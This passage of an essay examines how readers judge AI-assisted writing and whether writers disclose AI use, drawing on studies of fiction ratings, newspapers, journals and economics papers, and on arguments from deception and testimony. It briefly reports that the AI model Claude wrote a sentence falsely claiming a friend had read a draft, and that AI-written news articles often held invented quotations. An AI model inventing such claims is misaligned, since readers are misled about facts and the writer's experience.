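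Arthur Koestler, in *The Act of Creation* (1964), called this sort of reversal snobbery, because it confuses a picture with information about its origin. The philosopher Alfred Lessing partly agreed. In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), he argued that a forgery can be as beautiful as an original but lacks originality. Vermeer developed a new way of painting in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren copied it in the twentieth. We can't see that difference by looking harder at the canvas, because it depends on what other painters had already done.

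Denis Dutton, in "Artistic Crimes" (1979), gave a work's origin a larger role. He saw every artwork as a kind of performance, in which someone solves problems with limited means, and held that we can't fully understand the work without knowing what its maker achieved. If we admire a pianist's speed on a recording and then learn that an engineer sped up the tape, the recording sounds the same, but we were wrong about what the pianist achieved.

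If Lessing is right, a disclosure can justify a lower rating for originality but not for beauty. If Dutton is right, it can justify a lower opinion of the whole work, because a sonnet that a person struggled over for a month is a different achievement from an identical one that a model produced in seconds.

Dutton's critics can reply that we may admire the pianist less and still find the music just as exciting. The poet Dorothea Lasky, whose work was part of an experiment in which readers preferred AI-generated verse, takes this view of poems. Smithsonian Magazine quotes her as saying that if people had a good experience with a poem, "I don't care who wrote it". Critics can also reply that the comparison with forgery is unfair to writers who disclose AI help, because van Meegeren deceived his buyers, while these writers let readers judge what they did.

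A writer who used AI may still have achieved less. But if readers lower their ratings for that reason, they should lower them less when the writer did more of the work. Ratings of argumentative essays roughly fit this pattern, but ratings of the prize-winning stories don't. They fell as much for a person who had used AI as for AI alone, which is hard to justify with Dutton's argument.

Lessing's point about originality has a parallel in AI-assisted writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, writers who could use up to five AI-generated ideas produced stories that readers found more enjoyable and better written. But the stories were also more like one another, which nobody could notice by reading only one. Someone who reads a lot of fiction could reasonably take a disclosure as a sign of this similarity, though the similarity takes nothing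 away from someone who reads a single story.

The trained writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study faced this question when the researchers told them which passages were AI-generated. Of the 21 who gave interviews, several began to define good writing by its process and intention instead of its polish. One contrasted his slow revisions with AI's ability to produce something "super polished on the first attempt". This view may be considered, but it is also convenient for people who had just preferred the AI's passages and given reasons that concerned the words.

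### Sincerity in apologies and memoirs

Someone who sends an apology accepts responsibility as well as describing regret, and the recipient wants to know whether she means it. A memoir offers readers a real person's account of her own life. An essay in Down To Earth names lived experience as one of four things that make stories engaging, and AI has no such experience to draw on.

This kind of value can be entirely independent of the quality of the prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a related study by Chakrabarty, Dhillon and a colleague, reports results for each of the 30 authors whose books the researchers used for fine-tuning. General readers, who made up most of the judges, and trained judges together preferred the AI's writing for 28 of the 30. The margin was widest for Cheryl Strayed, for whom the AI won about 92% of the comparisons. Strayed is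 best known for *Wild*, a memoir of her long walk on the Pacific Crest Trail. An imitation may be better written than a person's attempt at the same passage, but readers of *Wild* also want to know that she made the walk.

Knowing who wrote a personal story also changes how people feel about it. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people read stories that resembled their own experiences. When they didn't know who wrote them, they felt more empathy for stories ChatGPT had generated to match theirs than for stories by real people (averages of 4.30 and 3.96). When they were told who wrote them, the averages were 4.02 and 3.93, too close to tell apart.

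Readers who feel less empathy for a story when told that AI generated it aren't necessarily biased. Empathy is a feeling for someone, not a reward for good writing, and no one had lived through the events in the generated stories. People do weep over fictional characters, so empathy doesn't require a real sufferer. But readers of a personal account, unlike readers of a novel, are meant to believe that the events happened.

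People can mean an apology they didn't write, just as couples can mean wedding vows taken from a prayer book. If a man asks a chatbot to help him apologise to his sister and agrees with every sentence it writes, his regret may be entirely real. But she has less evidence of it, because an hour spent searching for the right words would suggest that he cared, whereas a chatbot can write a fluent apology in seconds. That gives her reason to be less sure that he is sorry, but not to conclude that he isn't.

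Whether readers are right to rate a memoir lower depends largely on what the AI supplied. The divorce essayist's story is still her own, so readers get a true account, although the chatbot's changes hide a little of how she talks about her marriage. Readers who care about her exact wording have reason to rate the essay slightly lower, but not to treat it as if she had made the story up.

### Calling a text worse and valuing it less

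Valuing a text less is different from judging it to be worse. A woman may treasure a cake recipe in her grandmother's handwriting and care much less about a typed copy, without thinking that the copy gives worse instructions. Her preference isn't an error, because it is reasonable for her to care about her grandmother. She would be mistaken only if she claimed that the typed recipe made a drier cake.

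Questionnaires about AI writing mix these claims together. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of several qualities, including authenticity and atmosphere. Readers were right to find the story less authentic once they learned that ChatGPT wrote it. But a story's atmosphere comes from its words, which were the same for everyone. Readers who knew about the AI may have immersed themselves less and honestly reported feeling less atmosphere, but they would be wrong to blame the prose for that.

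The same distinction applies to the 16 fiction experiments. Readers can reasonably care about authenticity, but in some of the experiments they also rated the story's quality lower, which is harder to defend because they had just read the story.

Readers also may not value disclosed stories less. Participants in the same experiment said the story was worse but acted as though it was worth the same to them. We would expect the opposite from readers who thought it equally good and cared only about its origin. Curiosity about the ending may explain the mismatch.

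Attitudes to AI also affected the ratings in *Bot or not*. People with a more positive view of AI gave higher ratings to stories with an AI label, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. That is unsurprising if they were saying how much they valued a story. But if they were judging its quality, some of the ratings must be wrong, because a reader's view of AI doesn't change how good a story is.

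### A tutorial and a condolence letter

Suppose an engineer uses a chatbot to draft a tutorial on restoring a database from a backup and a letter to a colleague whose father has died. She checks the tutorial by running every command on a spare machine. For the letter, she makes sure that its one anecdote about the father is true and that she agrees with every sentence. She changes almost nothing in either text and tells her readers how she produced them.

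Origin matters to readers of the tutorial because they may be unable to spot a wrong command that could destroy their data. Her test removes most of that worry. Some doubt is still reasonable, since readers have only her word that she ran the test and their own systems may differ from hers. She can reduce the doubt by stating which software version she used and showing the output she got. Achievement hardly matters to someone who just wants the database back, though it would matter to an employer who had asked for the tutorial as a writing sample. Sincerity is irrelevant here. A reader who restores the database without trouble and then calls the instructions unclear because AI drafted them is mistaken.

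The colleague wants to know that the engineer was thinking of him. He isn't worried about factual errors or judging the letter's literary merit. Her check shows that the letter is true and that she stands by it, so it isn't insincere. But the check may have taken two minutes, and he would normally assume that a page of well-chosen words had taken her longer, so he can reasonably value the letter less. He might compare it to a printed sympathy card, which everyone knows the sender didn't write and to which many people add a line by hand.

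His reaction should also depend on how she used the chatbot. The letter is good evidence that she cares if she spent an hour telling the chatbot about his father and rejecting drafts that didn't sound like him, even though a model produced the final wording. It is very weak evidence if she just typed "condolence letter, colleague, father". Both letters could be equally graceful, and he would have no reason to call either one badly written.

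## How writers decide, and how often they disclose

If the divorce essayist cares only about her reputation, she has to weigh the certain cost of disclosing the chatbot's help, *D*, against the cost of exposure, *E*, which has probability *q*. Disclosure is the better choice only if

*q* > *D* / *E*

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss from disclosing, *D*, is 2 and the loss from being exposed, *E*, is 5. The writer does better to disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. If the chance is 10%, her average loss from staying silent is 0.5, a quarter of the loss from disclosing. Experiments on trust suggest that exposure does more harm than disclosure, but they don't show how much more for a published essay.

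### What the calculation leaves out

A writer may dislike hiding something from her readers even if they never find out. If *c* is how much staying silent bothers her, the threshold falls to (*D* − *c*) / *E*. With the same made-up numbers and a *c* of 1, she should disclose if the chance of exposure is above 20%. If *c* is more than 2, she should disclose even if she is certain that nobody will find out.

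Rules mostly raise *E*. If a magazine asks its contributors about AI and she says nothing, she could lose the magazine's future work as well as readers' good opinion if she is found out. If *E* rose from 5 to 20, the threshold would fall from 40% to 10%. A rule doesn't necessarily reduce *D*. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people knew disclosure was mandatory.

Writers who address the same readers repeatedly have more to lose. Suppose a columnist uses AI for 20 columns, each with a 5% chance of exposure. For one column, she loses 0.25 on average if she stays silent and 2 if she discloses. But the chance of at least one exposure in 20 columns is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and readers who learn about one column may doubt them all. If she then loses 5 for every column, or 100 in total, she loses 64 on average by staying silent and 40 by disclosing every time. If readers held only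 the exposed column against her, she would still lose much less by staying silent.

A writer who considers only her own reputation also leaves out the effects on other people. If she uses AI and doesn't say so, readers can infer slightly less from a missing disclosure, which hurts writers who really did work alone. Disclosing may make AI help seem slightly more ordinary, which helps the next person who discloses. Because she feels almost none of either effect herself, she will probably disclose less often than would be best for writers and readers together.

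### What writers think they need to disclose

Some writers don't weigh the drawbacks of disclosure because they see nothing that needs disclosing. In the vignette study by Fang and colleagues, people who imagined being the writer had 79.7% lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than people who imagined being the reader. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 80% of readers called disclosure necessary (odds of 4 to 1), about 45% of writers would (odds of about 0.8 to 1).

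The 79.7% gap between readers and writers applies only to one kind of case, in which, among other things, the writer had no clear plan and let the AI take the lead. The researchers' statistical model let the gap vary with how the writer had used AI. On the model's logarithmic scale, the gap in this case is −1.593. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it, the model adds 1.547, reducing the gap to −0.046. The disagreement then almost disappears, with writers' odds less than 5% below readers' odds.

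When writers steer the AI closely, the gap between readers and writers disappears, mainly because readers become less demanding. Close steering cut readers' odds of calling disclosure necessary by 71%. It raised writers' odds by about 36%, though the researchers didn't test that increase separately. They had expected writers, like readers, to see more need for disclosure when the AI led. Writers may have done the opposite because saying they directed every step reflects well on them, while admitting they let the AI lead would be embarrassing.

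The table shows how each aspect of AI use changed readers' odds. A number below 1 means that readers saw less need for disclosure.

| What the writer did | Readers' odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Steered the AI closely | 0.29 |
| Used AI for work she could have done without it | 0.47 |
| Kept much of the AI's wording | 2.56 |
| Put in a lot of time and effort | 0.95 (not significant) |

The second row is uncertain because the main text defines "high replaceability" as help the writer could have done without, while an appendix uses the label for help she needed. If the analysis used the appendix's definition, readers saw more need for disclosure when the writer could have managed alone.

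The result for effort is surprising, because readers often complain that writers who use AI haven't worked hard enough. The data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 62% higher, so effort could still matter. People could also think less of a writer for saving effort without believing that she has to disclose it. The purpose of the text made no detectable difference either.

Conscience seems to strongly affect whether people think writers should disclose AI help. The odds that people called disclosure necessary were about 8.5 times as high for each extra point on a five-point scale of how much they valued honesty about AI. Part of this association is circular, because people who have just said that a writer should disclose are likely to then say they value honesty about AI.

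### Leaving AI out of the credits

People were already leaving AI out of author credits before ChatGPT existed. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), by Fiona Draxler and colleagues, describes an experiment from July 2022 in which 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of one that the language model GPT-3 had generated, chose one from three generated postcards, and accepted one generated postcard unchanged. They then posted all four on a website with a blank field for the author.

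Participants often claimed authorship of AI-generated postcards that they didn't feel were their own. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect. In a second experiment, with 96 people, participants were less willing to credit an AI than a supposed human ghostwriter.

The researchers had people post to a website rather than write to a real friend, to reduce social pressure over whom to credit. Participants had little to lose by naming the AI, so fear of a penalty can't easily explain why they left it out. They may have thought of GPT-3 as a tool like a spellchecker, which few people credit. People's choices about an invented postcard are also a poor guide to what they would do with a published essay, for which they expect praise or payment.

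### Why writers hold back

More recent evidence suggests that fear now also plays a part. In August 2026, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't, and to say whether they would tell others about the AI. Only 52 people finished the survey, most of them highly educated and heavy users of AI, so it can show what reasons people have but not how common each reason is.

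Willingness to disclose depended on more than pride in the work. One person said that AI had helped clarify their thinking and that they weren't ashamed of the result, but they would still "have to be careful" about disclosing it because of the stigma. Others worried that a simple label would erase their contribution, and that people would react "as if I don't think for myself". Several preferred to explain what they had used AI for. A few wanted to disclose to be fair, including one who said that not disclosing mostly AI-generated work would mean "taking way more credit than I deserve".

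Whether people disclosed also depended on the audience. Some would tell colleagues but not clients. One lecturer kept quiet about a failed experiment with AI because colleagues were "in love with AI" and would not accept any criticism of it. In a workplace where everyone is expected to be enthusiastic about AI, people can therefore be penalized for criticizing it rather than for using it.

People in the survey said they could definitely have managed without AI on 42% of the tasks that felt like their own work, compared with 63% of the tasks that didn't. One respondent had given up writing children's books for lack of illustrations, and felt proud when AI made them possible. People can feel that a work is theirs because they had the vision for it, even when AI supplied a skill they lack. This is a likely source of conflict with readers, who may feel misled if they admire that skill.

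Some participants expressed similar fears when explaining themselves to Fang and colleagues. One wanted to disclose but worried that readers "may assume that my story was more AI-assisted than it actually is". That worry is reasonable, since readers of AI-labelled headlines assumed full automation. Another saw a risk in not disclosing, because readers might notice the AI and stop believing the writer.

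But only 102 of the 727 participants mentioned how other people would react, while 407 based their answer on what the AI had done. Others said that no rule required disclosure, that everyone uses AI now, or that using it was like asking a friend for advice. People imagining a situation may think less about their reputation than people about to publish, so these numbers probably understate writers' fear of how others will react. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025), an earlier paper by Fang and Lee, found very little research on how social pressures affect the decision to disclose.

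### Sharing the stigma with co-authors

An AI disclosure on a solo paper shows who used the AI, but on a paper with five authors, "we used ChatGPT" could refer to any of them. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, bases a model of disclosure on this difference and tests it on economics working papers, which are studies that economists circulate before journal publication.

In the model, one member of a team of *n* authors used the AI, and readers don't know which. If the team discloses, readers think there is a 1 in *n* chance that any particular author did it. If the team says nothing, readers still suspect with probability *r* that someone used AI. Disclosure therefore adds less to the suspicion of each author when readers are already suspicious or the team is large. If being known as the user would cost an author *s*, the extra cost of disclosure to each author is

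(*s* / *n*) × (1 − *r*)

Each author compares this with the personal loss from staying silent, which could come from conscience or a publisher's expectations. Suppose *s* is 5, *r* is 0.2 and each author loses 2 by staying silent. A solo author would lose 4 by disclosing, so she stays silent, but each member of a team of four would lose only 1, so they disclose. Fourie shows that larger teams should disclose more often even when readers adjust their suspicions to how often teams of each size disclose.

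The table shows what happened in 8,502 papers from January 2023 to October 2026.

| Number of authors | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 783 | 10.2% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 2,800 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 1,735 | 6.5% |
| 5 or more | 984 | 8.5% |

Solo authors disclosed most often, even though they have nobody to share the stigma with. Among papers with several authors, the rate rose with team size, as the model predicts. But people who write alone may differ from people who write in teams, so Fourie also compared papers by the same economist. In that comparison, disclosure rates no longer differed detectably between solo papers and papers by teams of any size.

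These results don't support the model, but they don't rule out a small effect of shared stigma. Fourie estimates that doubling the number of authors raises the disclosure rate by 1.36 percentage points. After he accounts for similarities between papers in the same series, the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.67 points to a rise of 3.38. Most of the useful variation comes from only about four series.

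The model also rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that everyone on a team feels the same about disclosure. If one reluctant author can block it, a larger team is more likely to include one. The second is that teams of all sizes are equally likely to use AI. An economist working alone may use it for jobs that a colleague would otherwise do. Among solo papers, 10.5% of those that thanked no research assistant disclosed AI use, compared with 6.1% of those that thanked one.

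Fourie, who had no coauthors to share the stigma with, disclosed in his first footnote that Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text of his paper.

### Newspapers

The best evidence on how often newspaper writers disclose AI use comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through the AI detector Pangram. It flagged 9.1% as containing AI-generated text. It classified just over half of these as entirely AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

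The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to look for disclosures. In 193 (96.5%), the writer did not disclose any use of AI. Most of these writers were not breaking a published rule, because the researchers found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers. Whether their silence was concealment therefore depends on what readers expected. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 76% of Americans said it was important to them to know whether a text was AI-generated.

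AI use varied widely by newspaper and type of article. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, but 1.7% in larger ones. It flagged 28% of weather reports. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of other articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were guests, such as politicians and executives, not staff columnists. Guests may know less about a newspaper's rules, and they don't depend on its readers every week as columnists do.

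Some writers can't disclose AI use because they don't know about it. Pangram classified one article as human-written but flagged a quotation in it as AI-generated. A source had probably sent the quotation to the reporter, and even a careful journalist could publish such text without realising that AI had produced it.

Failing to disclose AI use matters more if the AI articles are less reliable. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as entirely AI-written and 100 that it had classified as human-written. They found at least one false or invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. AI may not account for the whole difference, because small newspapers use it more and probably have fewer people to check facts. Whatever its cause, the difference matters to readers deciding how far to trust an article,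 and very few of these readers had been told about the AI.

Russell and colleagues ran a detector on opinion pieces going back to August 2022, some of which had been published three years earlier. A writer who estimates *q*, her chance of exposure, from today's detectors leaves out anyone who might check her work later with a better one.

### Journals and conferences

Researchers work under more rules than journalists, but for a long time they disclosed AI use just as rarely. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but they estimate that by then about 40 papers had used AI for each one that disclosed it.

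About 70% of the 5,114 journals in the wider study had a policy on AI, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. Yet AI use grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, about the share we would expect if the policies made no difference, though 76 papers are too few to be sure. He and Bu suggest that many authors didn't know the rules or weren't sure which uses counted, and that others feared reviewers would treat them more harshly.

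Their count is probably too low, because they looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, and some journals ask authors to disclose in a cover letter or an online form instead. The count also ends in early 2025, when many of the policies were new and papers written before them were still coming out.

Disclosure is much more common at two large conferences on artificial intelligence. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, which covers language technology, and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. EMNLP let authors disclose in the paper or on a checklist, while ICLR encouraged them to add a separate section on AI use.

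These disclosures were mostly about editing and often left out what other researchers wanted to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI help with each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). The scientists rated generating artificial data highest (4.02), followed by developing theoretical models and then proposing hypotheses (3.54). They rated most writing tasks near the bottom.

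| Content of the disclosure | Share of EMNLP disclosures | Share of ICLR disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| AI edited the paper | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| AI wrote or edited code | 23.3% | 16.1% |
| AI generated artificial data | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| The authors take responsibility for the work | 2% | 23% |

In the survey, 71% of the scientists expected a disclosure to say that the authors took responsibility, and 62% wanted to know how people had checked the AI's work. A list of tasks that AI had not done was the item they wanted least, but almost half of the ICLR disclosures included one. Authors may add such lists to protect themselves from readers who assume the worst.

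Authors disclose editing much more often than any other use of AI, perhaps because they mostly use it for editing. Or they may use it for other things too, but disclose only the use that will do them least harm. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how the authors used AI.

Some disclosures may not describe the paper they appear in. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. The detector Pangram classified the statement as AI-written. It says that AI helped only with the language and that the authors take full responsibility, which may be true of some of the 95 papers. But readers learn little about any one paper from a statement that so many unrelated authors could copy unchanged.

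Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an accurate disclosure can still help a writer if a conference's detector later flags her work for breaking the rules. She can show that she described her AI use before anyone asked. The calculation of *D* and *E* omits this benefit, which matters most to people who use AI lightly and fear that a detector will overestimate how much they used.

Economists are disclosing more as well. In the 24 working-paper series that Fourie studied, the share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.5% in the first half of 2023 to 6.2% in the first half of 2025, and reached 21.1% between July and October 2026. But about four in five disclosures mentioned work such as coding or data analysis, and far fewer than one paper in five disclosed help with the writing alone.

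### Comparing the rates

These figures can't be used to rank the groups by honesty, because the newspaper figure is the share of *flagged* articles with a disclosure, while the others are shares of all papers, including those whose authors never used AI.

| Texts | Date | Counted among | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US newspaper articles | June–September 2025 | 200 flagged articles | 3.5% |
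| Journal papers | January–March 2025 | All papers | 0.43% |
| EMNLP papers | 2025 | All accepted papers | 40% |
| ICLR papers | 2026 conference | All submissions | 64% |
| Economics working papers | July–October 2026 | All papers | 21.1% |

The share of papers that disclose AI use equals the share that involved AI multiplied by the share of those whose authors disclosed it. The economists' 21% could mean that 30% of papers involved AI and 70% of their authors disclosed it, which would be good news for readers. It could also mean that 90% involved AI and fewer than a quarter of their authors disclosed it, which would be bad news. We can't tell which is true from the count alone.

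The share of all submissions that disclosed AI use is a minimum for the share of AI-assisted submissions that did. About 62% of all ICLR submissions disclosed that AI had edited the text, so at least 62% of those edited with AI disclosed it, and more if some submissions were not edited with AI. For EMNLP the minimum is about a third. These minimums assume that the disclosures are true, which the 95 identical statements make less certain.

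The studies also counted different things. He and Bu looked for help with writing in two parts of each paper, while Fourie looked for any kind of AI use anywhere in the text. The dates matter too, because disclosure among economists more than tripled between early 2025 and late 2026. A writer at a local newspaper with no policy has to think of disclosing on her own, whereas ICLR's instructions to authors suggested a section for it.

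Detectors add another source of error. If a detector flags an article written without AI, the study counts its writer as having used AI without disclosing it. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, nearly all of them older than ChatGPT, which suggests that it wrongly flags about 1 human text in 1,000. At that rate, only about 170 of the 17,059 flagged newspaper articles would be mistakes. Even if the error rate were ten times as high, about 90% of the flags would be right. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but even if half of the 200 flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would still be only 7%.

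The same error rate makes a larger share of flags wrong where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged only 0.7% of ordinary news articles in the three national newspapers, and about one in seven of those flags would be wrong. A detector also can't show what the AI did. When it labels an article a mixture of human and AI writing, the writer may have asked AI to smooth a paragraph or to write half the article, and many readers would expect a disclosure only in the second case.

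He and Bu estimated AI use in journals with a statistical method that works across many papers without identifying individual ones. They acknowledge that it may wrongly count formulaic technical prose, or the prose of people writing in a second language, as AI-written. If actual use was half their estimate, there were 20 papers with AI help for each disclosure instead of 40.

Detectors also miss a lot of AI use. Fourie's detector flagged the prose in only about one in seven of the economics papers that disclosed AI use, partly because help with code leaves no trace in the writing. An estimate of total AI use based on the detector would therefore leave out most papers that disclosed it.

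Writers disclosed AI use in 3.5% of the newspaper articles and about 12% of the economics papers that detectors flagged for AI use. This is the fairest comparison, and it suggests that economists disclosed more often. But the two studies used different detectors, and some of the economics papers are from 2026, when disclosure had become more common. Some of the economists who disclosed may also have mentioned only AI help with their code, not with the prose that the detector flagged.

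## Whether writers owe readers the information

Most of the newspaper writers who failed to disclose AI use broke no published rule, but they may still have wronged their readers. A contributor who accepts a magazine's disclosure rule has a duty to disclose because she agreed to. Without a rule, the duty needs another basis, and the main candidates are deception, testimony, readers' freedom to choose, fair credit and shared trust.

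### Silence that misleads

The simplest argument is that silence about AI help can deceive:

1. Readers who see a person's name on a text reasonably assume that she chose the words.
2. If AI chose them, this belief is false, and it matters to readers.
3. It is wrong to knowingly leave people with a false belief that matters to them if you helped to cause it and could easily correct it.
4. So a writer should say so if AI chose her words.

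Macquarie University's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* defends a version of this argument, with an exception for trivial cases. One of its examples is a man who has AI write a eulogy for a friend. If he was too overcome by grief to finish it before the funeral, and he endorsed what the AI produced, he may stay silent about using AI. His silence still deceives the mourners in a way that is open to moral objection, but his grief outweighs the wrong.

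Even if silence isn't lying, not mentioning AI help can mislead readers when convention gives a byline a definite meaning. Writers don't tell readers how many drafts they wrote or whether a husband suggested the ending. But a student who hands in an essay under her own name implicitly claims to have written it, because everyone knows what a name on a student essay means.

Whether writers deceive readers by not mentioning help depends largely on convention. Listeners know that presidents employ speechwriters, and they take a president's speech as a statement of his position rather than a sample of his prose, so his silence about the speechwriter deceives hardly anyone. Magazine readers likewise know that editors change what contributors write, so they don't treat correct spelling in an article as evidence that its author can spell.

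This doesn't excuse all ghostwriting. People have argued about it for over a century (Fortune, 2026). A ghostwritten love letter can be a serious deception, and scholarly publishers treat hiding an author as a breach of ethics. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) applies the same standard to researchers who conceal that AI supplied a paper's intellectual content rather than just polishing its language.

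AI differs from a ghostwriter mainly in price. A commenter on the online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) points out that paying someone to expand a rough draft would raise nearly the same problem, but few people could afford it. People rarely hired ghostwriters for thank-you notes, so recipients have no convention for expecting that someone else may have written one.

Such a convention may be forming. Zhu and Molnar found that people reading ordinary emails gave the sender full credit for the words, but many academic readers already suspect AI. A writer who says nothing therefore probably deceives a friend who gets her thank-you note, but may not deceive a conference reviewer who suspects every author of using AI. If readers come to think AI help is as likely as not, silence will leave them uncertain rather than deceived, and this argument for disclosure will be much weaker.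 But readers won't all change their expectations at once, so a writer who knows that AI help is common may still be writing to someone who doesn't, such as a grandmother.

Disclosure also doesn't answer every complaint. After the 2023 shootings at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University sent students a message about caring for one another, with a line in tiny type saying that it was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students still objected, because they thought the senders should have written the message themselves. Fortune quotes one who complained that the senders "can't be bothered to reflect on it" themselves. The university apologised.

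### A writer's word

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of one person telling another something, such as a stranger giving directions. Much of what we know about history, science and one another comes from testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. Philosophers disagree about why we are justified in believing what people tell us. On one view, a speaker's words are evidence, like a thermometer reading, and we should trust them to the extent that such words are usually right.

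On the assurance view, a speaker also gives her word, inviting the listener to trust her and accepting responsibility if what she says turns out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* list Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran among this view's supporters. A thermometer can't give its word, and according to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), neither can a language model, which learns from the products of human testimony but assumes no responsibility for what it generates.

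The assurance view leads to a second argument for disclosure:

1. Readers who take a writer's word for something rely on her to believe it, to have good reasons for it and to answer for it.
2. A writer who publishes AI's sentences may not believe them or be able to defend them.
3. Readers can't tell this from the text.
4. So she should tell them that the sentences came from AI.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, by a forum writer called TsviBT, argues more broadly that readers should respond differently to identical texts if the thinking behind them was quite different. Readers want to ask the author follow-up questions, watch her change her mind and trust her less if she proves wrong. An author who can later blame the AI for a mistake has not staked her reputation on the text. TsviBT adds that even if AI models have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

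The discussion forum LessWrong drew on this essay for its March 2026 policy on AI text. The announcement says that passing off AI's sentences as your own misinforms readers about what you believe. For example, when someone asks why you are so confident of a claim, you may reread it and find that you are less confident than it sounds.

Many texts don't depend on anyone's word, though. One commenter on TsviBT's essay compares two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unproven claim about whole numbers. Anyone with a computer can check the number, so it doesn't matter if AI found it. The second collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if AI had made them up. The testimony argument therefore applies to the extent that readers have to take the writer's word.

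It also isn't clear that a writer must choose her own words to vouch for a text. Lawyers often draft witness statements. The witness corrects the draft and signs it, and the other side can question her about it in court. The statement is her testimony because she knows whether each sentence is true and has to answer for it. A writer who checks an AI draft this carefully gives readers much the same assurance about its facts.

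Claims about the writer's own experience are harder to check. A model may write "I was surprised to find", and the writer may let it stand because it sounds plausible. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026) contains an accidental example. Stafiniak's co-author, the AI model Claude, wrote that a friend had challenged the pair after reading a draft. Stafiniak left the sentence in but added in brackets that the friend had never seen the article.

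Checking a draft sentence by sentence also won't show what it leaves out or whether it stresses the right things. Readers rely on an expert to decide what matters most in her article. One LessWrong moderator cares less about false statements beginning with "I" than about the writer's implied promise that each sentence is worth including.

Writers may also overestimate how carefully they have checked. One LessWrong contributor asked whether he could declare that he stood by a post as firmly as if he had written it himself. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that he didn't trust people to apply it, since even experienced members often got it wrong.

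Mirończuk (2026) says in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that readers need "authorial warrant", which is a writer's ability to understand, justify and defend each claim. Disclosure doesn't show whether a writer has this ability. For example, a researcher can accurately report that AI suggested her citations without having read any of them.

Testimony therefore supports a duty to check claims more strongly than a duty to disclose AI help. A writer shouldn't make claims in her own voice that she can't defend, even if she discloses the AI's help. If she can defend them all, learning about the AI gives readers of a factual article little more assurance. Disclosure is most useful when a writer openly publishes ideas she can't fully vouch for. Stafiniak credits Claude on every article on his blog and says the articles don't faithfully record his considered views. He keeps some of Claude's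 arguments because they are interesting. Readers who know this can treat the articles as conjectures.

### Readers' time

In February 2026 a developer's blog post popularised the reply "ai;dr", short for "AI; didn't read". Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, quotes its whole argument: "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?"

The complaint suggests an argument for disclosure based on respect for readers' choices. People have limited time and are entitled to decide how to spend it for their own reasons. Some would skip a text, skim it or check it more carefully if they knew that AI wrote it. The writer can tell them in one line. If she says nothing so that they will keep reading, she is making the choice for them.

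Suppose a writer saves two hours by publishing a wordy AI draft instead of her own short version. If 500 people each spend five extra minutes reading it, they lose almost 42 hours in total. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, decided to enforce disclosure for a similar reason. It describes posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Disclosure lets readers choose whether to read AI-generated posts.

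But readers aren't entitled to a fact just because they want it. Some might also skip an essay if they knew the author's age or how she votes, and she doesn't owe them either fact. Defenders of disclosure need to explain why AI use is different. One answer is that writing used to take time, which gave readers some reason to think that the writer considered the text worth reading. AI saves most of that time without changing how the text looks.

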